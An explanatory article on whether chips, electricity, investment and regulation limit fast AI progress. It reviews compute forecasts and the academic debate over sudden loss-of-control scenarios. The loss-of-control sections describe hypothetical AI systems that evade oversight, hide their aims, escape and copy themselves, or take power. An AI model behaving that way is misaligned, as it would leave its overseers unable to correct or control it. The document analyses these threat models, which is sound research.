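# Chips, electricity, money and politics as limits on fast AI progress

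## What AI progress depends on

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) improve their systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Few companies can supply these chips or pay for them, and the largest data centres that house them draw as much electricity as a city. Researchers disagree about how much these needs limit AI progress. The disagreement matters for AI safety because some of the gravest scenarios involve AI systems that improve very quickly and then escape human control. Some scholars find such scenarios less plausible because they ignore the chips, power stations, money and political permission that the improvement would need. Others reply that supplies will keep growing, or that AI could improve its own software on existing chips.

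### Compute and its uses

Compute is the amount of calculation that a developer uses or has available. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Today's leading AI models are neural networks: large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training is the process of setting these numbers. The computer runs a piece of text through the network, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the standard approximation for the cost:

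training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations each parameter takes part in when the network makes its prediction, plus about four more when the computer works out the correction.

AI laboratories use compute to train final models, to run finished models (called inference), for instance to answer users' questions, and to run experiments that show which ideas work before they commit to a final training run. Experiments take a surprisingly large share. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, the last spread over several years. The training figure includes a good deal of experimentation, though, and Epoch AI concluded that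 most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives the same result for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates about $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference. All of these figures rest on leaks, company filings and estimates, so the proportions are more reliable than the exact amounts.

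Frontier AI companies spend heavily on experiments because they have many plausible research directions and must test them at scale, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run is therefore a poor guide to how much compute progress requires. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but the whole development of GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more, according to Epoch AI.

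### Why more compute has meant more capable models

Extra compute lets developers train a larger network on more text, and both changes reduce the network's errors in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

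*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, shows how a developer uses such a law. Meta's researchers first trained many small models on compute budgets between 6e18 FLOP (a 6 followed by 18 zeros) and 1e22 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the one that made the fewest errors. They fitted a curve through these best sizes and extended it to the budget they planned to use, 3.8e25 FLOP, nearly four thousand times that of the largest experiment. The curve suggested a model with 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. They built one with 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. A similar extrapolation only slightly underestimated the large model's score on a test of science questions.

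A scaling law is an observed pattern that is not guaranteed to hold, and it predicts technical error, which need not translate into usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Since then, developers have drawn more of their gains from using compute to let models work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to inference.

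The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Over the same period, algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, meaning that developers need about a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability. The data are compatible with anything from a twofold to a sixfold improvement. If both trends held for another year, the largest training run would be worth about fifteen of today's (5 × 3), or between ten and thirty across the range for efficiency. Efficiency gains also depend on compute, because researchers find more efficient algorithms largely by running experiments.

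### Where a unit of compute comes from

The supply chain begins with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. TSMC of Taiwan buys them to make processors designed by other companies, especially Nvidia, which holds an estimated 80–95% of the market for top-end AI chips. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) puts TSMC's share of AI chip manufacture at about 90%. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates, then joins the processor and memory in one unit. In 2024 Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the steps limiting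 chip output.

Server makers mount the finished units in racks, along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. Many firms can do this, but ownership of the data centres that house the racks is more concentrated. Muldoon and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the world's cloud capacity for training advanced models. A data centre also needs a grid connection, which normally has to come from the local utility. The power stations that supply the grid have many owners, but a large new station takes years to build, so some data-centre companies have contracted directly with existing plants.

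AI progress also depends on money and politics. Most of the money comes from a few very large technology companies. According to Quartz (2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. Local and regional authorities grant the permits for buildings, water and power lines, and residents can oppose them, as activists in Santiago, Chile, have done. National governments set the trade rules. The United States has subsidised domestic chip plants and, as Muldoon and colleagues note, prohibited chip makers from selling to its adversaries.

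The links in this chain have different lead times, meaning the time between deciding to build something and having it ready for use. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, whereas a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build. A company that speeds up one link may therefore end up waiting for another. Because the chain is narrow, a few actors also have unusual leverage. An accident or an export ban at ASML or TSMC would affect every AI developer that buys advanced chips.

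A single developer can for a time expand its AI compute faster than world supply grows, by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A shortage that slows the industry as a whole therefore may not slow the leading developer, at least until its share has grown very large.

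### The compute in one training run

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the models in Meta's 2024 account, is an old model by now, but Meta published the details that most developers keep secret. It trained the model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can carry out about 1e15 FLOP per second at the precision Meta used, and Epoch AI gives the length of the run as 72 days, or about 6.2 million seconds. In practice the chips achieved roughly 40% of their maximum speed. Multiplying these together gives:

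16,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 4e25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8e25. As an independent check, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is also about 3.8e25.

The 40% arises because chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, either from their own memory or from one another, and not because of carelessness. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model has to be spread over at least eleven chips, which then exchange results continually. Fast networks and good memory therefore matter nearly as much as fast processors.

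The same multiplication shows where further growth can come from. Perfect utilisation would multiply the total by 2.5. A full-year run would multiply it by about five, but Epoch AI thinks longer runs are unlikely, because a laboratory that waits so long misses the better algorithms that appear in the meantime. Together the two would give a factor of about thirteen, less than two years of growth at the fivefold annual rate. Everything beyond that has to come from more or faster chips (including chips that gain speed by calculating at lower precision), which is why debates about limits focus on factories and power stations.

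The largest single computing site had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI puts the doubling time at seven months. Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by counting H100 equivalents, each with the peak performance of one H100. At the same utilisation, the later site could perform about 1.9e27 FLOP in 72 days, almost fifty times the Llama total. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranks a campus that Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle first as of November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI infers many of these numbers from satellite images of cooling equipment, and a site of this size usually divides its capacity among many jobs, so 1.9e27 FLOP is what the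 site could do in principle, not the size of any known training run.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. For this to happen, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use them that way. People would also have to deploy the systems somewhere that gave them the opportunity. According to the report, which draws on evidence up to December 2025, existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

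Not everyone defines loss of control so strictly. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions from governments, companies and researchers and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, allows for a loss of control from which people recover. Stix and colleagues propose ranking cases by severity and persistence, from deviations that operators can contain fairly easily up to human extinction. The stricter meaning is the relevant one here, because a chatbot can break a rule without using large amounts of electricity.

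Scenarios also differ in how fast they unfold. In a sudden version, little time passes between the first clear warning and the point when people can no longer intervene. Much of the early literature described something like this, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls a threshold event, where a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. In a gradual version, people lose control over years, perhaps without any system resisting them, as institutions hand over more decisions to AI and lose the ability to take them back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual emergence more likely.

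The speed of a loss of control is separate from the speed of AI progress. Capabilities could improve rapidly while people kept control of the systems, or control could fail abruptly after a decade of slow improvement. Shortages of chips and electricity are most relevant to scenarios in which a rapid rise in capability causes the loss of control, because that rise would require compute. They are much less reassuring about gradual scenarios, in which dependence on AI may well deepen as data centres are built.

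### The dispute

Critics of the sudden scenarios say that proponents overlook the need for factories, power stations, investors and permits, and that the scenarios are much less plausible once one accounts for these. Those who expect the inputs to keep growing answer that the industry has so far managed to build what it needed. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that developers could probably carry out training runs of 2e29 FLOP by 2030, about 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, if they were willing to pay for them. A third group thinks hardware may matter less than either side assumes, because AI systems that took over AI research might improve algorithmic efficiency fast enough to set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates without more chips. The groups disagree partly about how quickly manufacturers can produce chips and memory, how soon utilities can deliver electricity,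 and whether investors, governments and local residents will cooperate. The harder disagreements are about AI itself: whether more research effort can make up for scarce compute or the need to run experiments limits progress, whether advanced AI could design and build its way around the physical limits, and how much infrastructure a system would need to escape human control, given how much people have already built.

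## The view that loss-of-control scenarios ignore their preconditions

Critics of sudden loss-of-control scenarios say that the people who describe them assume AI capability will keep rising, although a shortage of chips, electricity, money or permission could slow or stop progress. The critics argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain why such shortages won't hold progress back, and that until someone does, policymakers have little reason to put the prediction ahead of harms that AI already causes.

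### A review of the academic literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026, *AI and Ethics*) looked for such explanations in academic work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, for publications that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, 159 in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science. Removing duplicates left 188, and reading the abstracts cut these to 110. After reading those in full, the reviewers kept the 81 papers that met their criteria for inclusion. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

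They ask how each paper defines AI and risk and connects the two, how it handles time, probability and plausibility, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions it discusses.

The reviewers found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks, and that a considerable share include consciousness or sentience in their definitions. Authors often switch from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, without saying what would count as AGI. Numerical forecasts are very common. One paper argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years.

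The third question produced the starkest result, which is that almost none of the papers discuss the conditions that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues list what is missing, including international conflict over chips, financial bubbles, inflation and the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands. They name a few exceptions, such as *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), which discusses resource limits at length, but they do not count how many papers mention each condition. They argue that this omission makes the scenarios possible, because an author who leaves out factories and governments can portray AI as an agent that grows by itself. They conclude that these futures are speculative worries that policymakers should not prioritize.

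They derive a checklist from the findings for readers of such papers. Readers should ask whether an author infers general progress from games and benchmarks, how freely the author equates machines with people, and whether the subject shifts from AI to AGI along the way. Readers should also ask what would prove that AGI had arrived, and whether the author expects superhuman abilities to emerge from more computing power alone. Other items cover what shape of growth the author assumes, whether the author treats catastrophe as calculable, and the paper's tone. On preconditions, readers should check whether the argument accounts for economic, material and political factors, including ownership, infrastructure and regulation. The last item is whether the authors or their employers gain from drawing attention to AI.

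### Neglecting a condition and showing that it fails

The review establishes an omission, and its conclusion about plausibility needs something more. Suppose that a scenario can only happen if chip production keeps growing. Then

P(scenario) = P(chips keep growing) × P(scenario, given that they do)

An author who never mentions chips has in effect set the first term to 1. This hardly matters if the true value is 0.95, but it overstates the risk twentyfold if the true value is 0.05. Bareis and colleagues recorded whether papers discuss such conditions, but did not estimate how likely the conditions are to hold. For some of the missing items, the direction of the effect is also unclear. Conflict over chips could leave developers short of hardware, but it could also lead governments to pay for more factories.

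Many papers can reasonably leave out these limits. One paper in the sample uses computability theory to argue that people could not contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The argument concerns what would follow if such a system existed, so the price of electricity doesn't affect it. The omission is a fault in papers that give a date or a probability for loss of control. A prediction that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 depends on there being enough chips, electricity and money by then, and critics are right to ask for an argument that there will be.

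Some authors also address a precondition and reject it, rather than ignoring it. Bareis and colleagues themselves cite a work by Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the argument, which may be wrong, that advanced AI depends mainly on a conceptual breakthrough and much less on hardware supply.

The choice of databases also limits what the finding shows. The reviewers expected indexed journals to require well-argued articles, but they concede that the databases miss some publications and seemingly some scientific views. They mention this mainly to explain why they found so few critics. Searching only these databases also excluded much of the work that takes inputs seriously, because most models of AI progress that include hardware appeared as reports or on forums. The search would also have missed economists who study AI and growth without using the phrase "existential risk". The finding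 is therefore good evidence about one body of journal articles up to September 2024, but weak evidence about what the people most worried about AI have considered.

To show that sudden scenarios are implausible, a critic has to argue that their preconditions probably won't be met, or at least that they will slow progress.

### Thorstad's argument about growth

The philosopher Thorstad makes an argument of this kind against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow as fast as the hypothesis claims.

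The rate has to be extraordinary. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is hardly an explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore proposed a model with faster growth:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also let recalcitrance fall as 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. The growth rate is then proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In his version, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at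 18.

Thorstad raises five considerations against this. One is that such growth is so unusual that its advocates need very strong evidence that it will occur and continue, not just that it is possible. The other four are reasons to expect a slowdown.

Good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law), but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that handing the research to machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

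Chip progress, however, held steady for four decades despite falling research productivity, because companies kept adding researchers and money. AI that did research would be a fast-growing supply of researchers, so the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

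Thorstad argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers could speed up nine tenths of a computation without limit, but not the last tenth, the whole would run at most ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That seems right, but bottlenecks can still leave room for fast progress. If the same arithmetic applied to AI research, and a tenth of the work could not be sped up, the field could still fit ten years of progress into one. How much protection such a limit offers depends on the share of the work that cannot speed up.

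Thorstad's next reason is physical limits. Packing more transistors into a given area raises the energy that has to pass through it, which may overheat the chip. The smallest transistors he describes are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These facts explain why many experts expect Moore's law to end, or think it already has. They are weaker evidence of a limit on total compute, which developers can also increase by buying more chips. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, far faster than transistor counts. The limit that matters is therefore how many chips factories can make and power stations can run, which Thorstad's article does not estimate.

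Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But this result depends on the scale, which weakens the argument. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds. Thorstad can reply that his opponents need to say which scale measures the power to take control, and so far they have not agreed on one.

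Together, the five points make a strong case against growth like that in Bostrom's model. Recent measurements are consistent with that case. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports an estimate by METR, an evaluation non-profit, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, and pointed out that its spending on compute seemed to be growing faster still. A doubling is a marked acceleration, but it is far less than in Bostrom's model, where growth reaches infinity in eighteen months.

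Loss of control might not need anything like that curve. Thorstad recognises that others argue for existential risk without a singularity, but says that they have more to prove. They must show that a system could take power even if rivals and governments had time to react, that it could do so without near-magical abilities, and that people should act now against a more distant danger. He thinks nobody has yet shown these things, but does not claim that nobody could.

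### Institutions as a limit on speed

Governments, firms and professions could restrain AI even if chips were plentiful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: inventing a method, turning it into a product, a person's or firm's decision to use it, and its spread through society.

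The need to show that a product is safe slows the move from method to product. AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because developers could not put many more cars on the road until the existing ones had proved safe enough. In hospitals, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make buyers cautious, and regulators often turn that caution into rules.

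Habit and organisation slow the later stages. Electric motors did little for productivity until factory owners redesigned their buildings and workplaces around them, nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that capability is dangerous only when it comes with power, and that organisations hand over power gradually. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone let it run a factory. Rules on finance and safety would also obstruct a system that had hidden its aims. They leave military AI out of the analysis.

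Much of this is persuasive for systems that companies sell and customers adopt. It is less persuasive for a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, since that harm would not depend on a hospital or regulator approving the system. The essay does allow for an AI agent that escapes and copies itself, but the defences it proposes are better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure. How well those would work has little to do with how slowly organisations adopt new tools. The authors' confidence also rests partly on a prediction that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes both parts of that prediction but grants that the authors are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market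 will change.

The essay's argument is meant to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, which distinguishes it from Thorstad's. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the same writers, addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. They do not expect this to lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems themselves, and better technical design cannot remove those.

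Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since added a condition. He defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, which he says people should take seriously. In a later note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads, he argues that the company is nowhere near an intelligence explosion. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to delegate. But he calls that bottleneck essential for staying in control, and warns that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could remove it. He suggests regulating such loops directly. This narrows the original claim considerably, to one that human institutions limit the speed of AI as long as people remain part of the process, which is partly for the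 laboratories to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, still list the 2025 essay as the foundation of their work and are expanding it into a book.

### Multiplying the conditions

A critic can also estimate the probability of each precondition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest set a high bar for AGI: it had to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean that it costs under $25 an hour and is widely used. They listed ten necessary events and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

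| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
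| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five conditions account for most of the reduction, bringing the product down to about 1%. The five possible derailments together reduce it by a further factor of less than three.

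The obvious objection is that the factors are correlated. If ten steps each have a 58% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But suppose the steps share a cause. There is a one-in-five chance that conditions favour AI, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success; otherwise each has a 50% chance. The average for a single step is still 58%, but the chance that all ten succeed rises to about 7%. Money could be such a shared cause, since investors would have good reason to fund chips and power stations once someone had found a way to build AGI.

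Allyn-Feuer and Sanders foresaw the objection. Multiplying is correct if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and they say that theirs do. They expect chip production to grow much faster than it would in a world without AGI. They also point out that some correlations make AGI less likely, because governments that saw it coming would be more likely to regulate it or go to war over it. The method is therefore sound, but it is doubtful whether anyone can judge ten such conditional probabilities reliably. It is hard to imagine a world in which five unlikely things have already happened, and estimates that partly reflect present conditions instead make the product too small.

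The deadline is still seventeen years away, so none of the ten questions is settled, but some of the reasoning behind them is already out of date. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that nobody knew how to make the necessary algorithms. By 2026, according to Narayanan, AI was writing essentially all the code at many companies, although they still needed their engineers. The two also doubted that investors would pay for a huge expansion while returns were uncertain, yet four American companies' capital spending reached $413 billion in 2025. Their estimate of running costs looks the most dated. It starts from the human brain, which they rate at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second, the peak output of at least 100,000 H100 chips. About a dozen such chips can hold a copy of Llama 3.1 405B. That model is far from AGI, but it suggests that useful intellectual work may need much less hardware than the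 brain comparison implies. The two did allow for an error of four orders of magnitude either way.

If the three affected factors rise to, say, 90% for algorithms, 60% for running costs and 70% for chips and power, the product is 3.4%, which is more than eight times the original figure but still low. The questions about robots, war and regulation are nearly as open as they were in 2023.

The estimate also applies less to sudden loss of control than its subject suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish scenarios in which AI does ordinary work in bulk from those in which it performs one exceptional feat, such as designing a virus that kills everyone, and their estimate concerns the first kind. A feat performed only once can be very expensive, so it does not require cheap operation or a massive expansion of chip production. If those two factors are removed and the rest are left unchanged,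 the product rises from 0.4% to about 5%. That figure would be the chance that the remaining conditions hold, and does not account for whether such a system would turn against people or succeed if it did.

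## The view that the inputs will keep growing

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a massive expansion of chips and electricity a 46% chance. Other researchers have assessed the same precondition by estimating how much each supply chain could deliver by a given year. Those who expect the inputs to keep growing accept that there are limits, but they argue that developers will reach much larger scales before the limits stop them, and that companies and governments will raise the limits by building more capacity.

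### How large a training run could get by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an influential forecast of whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four possible limits, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be feasible, giving a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

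| Limit | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2–45 gigawatts (GW) across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Set by signal delays | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Taking the four constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible. Electricity would run short first, followed by chips. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which is also roughly the increase from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write coherent text, to GPT-4.

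A run of that size needs nearly 20 million H100 equivalents. If one developer can obtain a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply must be about 100 million. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30–100% a year, in line with manufacturers' plans for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

The data estimate starts from the roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 7.5e28 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), somewhat short of the target. Images and video might triple the data, and since the matching model would also be three times as large, the feasible run would grow about ninefold. Epoch AI left out AI-generated text, which could extend the supply further but might double the compute a run needs.

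Latency, the delay before a result arrives, limits the size of a training run. The computer must adjust the model's parameters after each batch of training text before it can start the next. Larger models take longer over each batch and need more batches, so beyond some size a run would take too long however many chips it used. This limit is well above the others. Even spreading the work across the United States would add little delay. Synchronising sites along an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre takes about 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million adjustments in 300 days. Developers can therefore draw power from several regional grids for one run.

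### The electricity for one run

The power calculation begins with Llama 3.1 405B and its 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, which brings the total to about 1,700 watts per chip:

16,000 chips × 1,700 watts ≈ 27 megawatts

Training compute had been growing 4.1-fold a year. After six more years at that rate, a training run would be about 5,000 times as large. If nothing else changed, it would need 135 GW of power, more than a quarter of average US electricity generation in 2023.

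Epoch AI expected three developments to reduce this. The amount of computing that chips do per watt had been improving by about 28% a year, which comes to roughly a factor of four by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would give another factor of two, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in that format. New number formats have taken three to four years to spread in the past, according to Epoch AI, so a switch by 2030 was a reasonable guess. Finally, training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, and would be three times as long by 2030. A longer run saves no energy, but it spreads the work over more time, so fewer chips have to run at once. The result is:

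27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

To see whether a developer could get 6 GW, Epoch AI projected that American data-centre capacity would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have about 8 GW, a thin margin over the 6 GW it needs. The 6 GW figure also assumes that training runs will get longer. If they don't, the run would need about 17 GW, twice what the company would have.

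Developers could pay for more growth in power supply than utilities had forecast, because electricity is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI calculated that building gas-fired power plants and running them for one training run would add about 20% to the cost of H100 chips, or about 40% by 2030 as chips become cheaper. Money alone may not get the plants connected in time. The forecast also does not establish whether anyone will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the chips. Epoch AI thought this plausible because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and AI that captured a small part of that would justify a very large investment.

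### The forecast a year later

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the analysis and concludes that training compute, investment, data, hardware and energy use can all stay on trend until 2030. The largest models would then use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The report gives two credible reasons for a slowdown. The first is that investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly, and the second is that chips or energy could run short. Automating AI research could also break the trend, but it would more likely speed progress up.

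The 2024 assumption that frontier training runs would get longer already looked doubtful, because runs seemed to have settled at about two months. The report extrapolates from the power that past runs used and estimates that the largest run in 2030 will use about 10 GW.

The report's own figures also imply that the trend cannot last much beyond 2030. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total AI computing capacity was growing only 2.3-fold. This was possible because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of that capacity. At those rates the share roughly doubles every year, reaching 20% after three years and 80% after five. No developer is likely to get 80% of the world's AI chips for one run, so training compute will eventually have to grow no faster than total capacity. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that training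 compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, an increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

A slowdown around 2030 could come too late to prevent dangerous capabilities, depending on how much compute they require. Epoch AI says nobody knows how much more scaling AGI would take, or whether scaling would be enough. Its forecasts are therefore a reply to critics who doubt the supply of inputs, but they cannot establish that supply will reach the level dangerous capabilities require before it hits its limits.

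### Mobilising industry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident on both points. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that companies and eventually governments will build whatever is needed for AI once they see how much it is worth. He projects that training compute will keep growing about tenfold every two years.

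| Year | H100 equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster and Epoch AI's central forecast both represent a 10,000-fold increase in compute over GPT-4, but the cluster uses about seventeen times as much power. Most of the difference comes from efficiency. Aschenbrenner allowed for only a small improvement in energy use per chip and did not assume longer training runs.

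He thinks even 100 GW, more than a fifth of American electricity production, is within reach. About 1,200 new gas wells would supply the fuel. Forty drilling rigs, each completing three wells a month, could drill them in ten months, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build. He concedes that making enough turbines would be harder. For chips, TSMC would have to build dozens of new plants, and he worries that it may not try. He says the barriers to building in the United States are "entirely self-made", citing permitting rules, utility regulation and climate commitments, and he wants the government to override them for national security.

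Aschenbrenner expects worldwide AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of American GDP. He points out that British investors put about 40% of a year's GDP into railways between 1841 and 1850, and that governments borrowed far more in the world wars. These precedents show that a rich country can afford the build-out, but they are weaker evidence that it can happen quickly, since the railways took a decade and the wartime governments had powers over industry that nobody has yet claimed for AI. Aschenbrenner also thinks AGI will quite likely need a cluster of only $100 billion or less, in which case much of this investment would be unnecessary.

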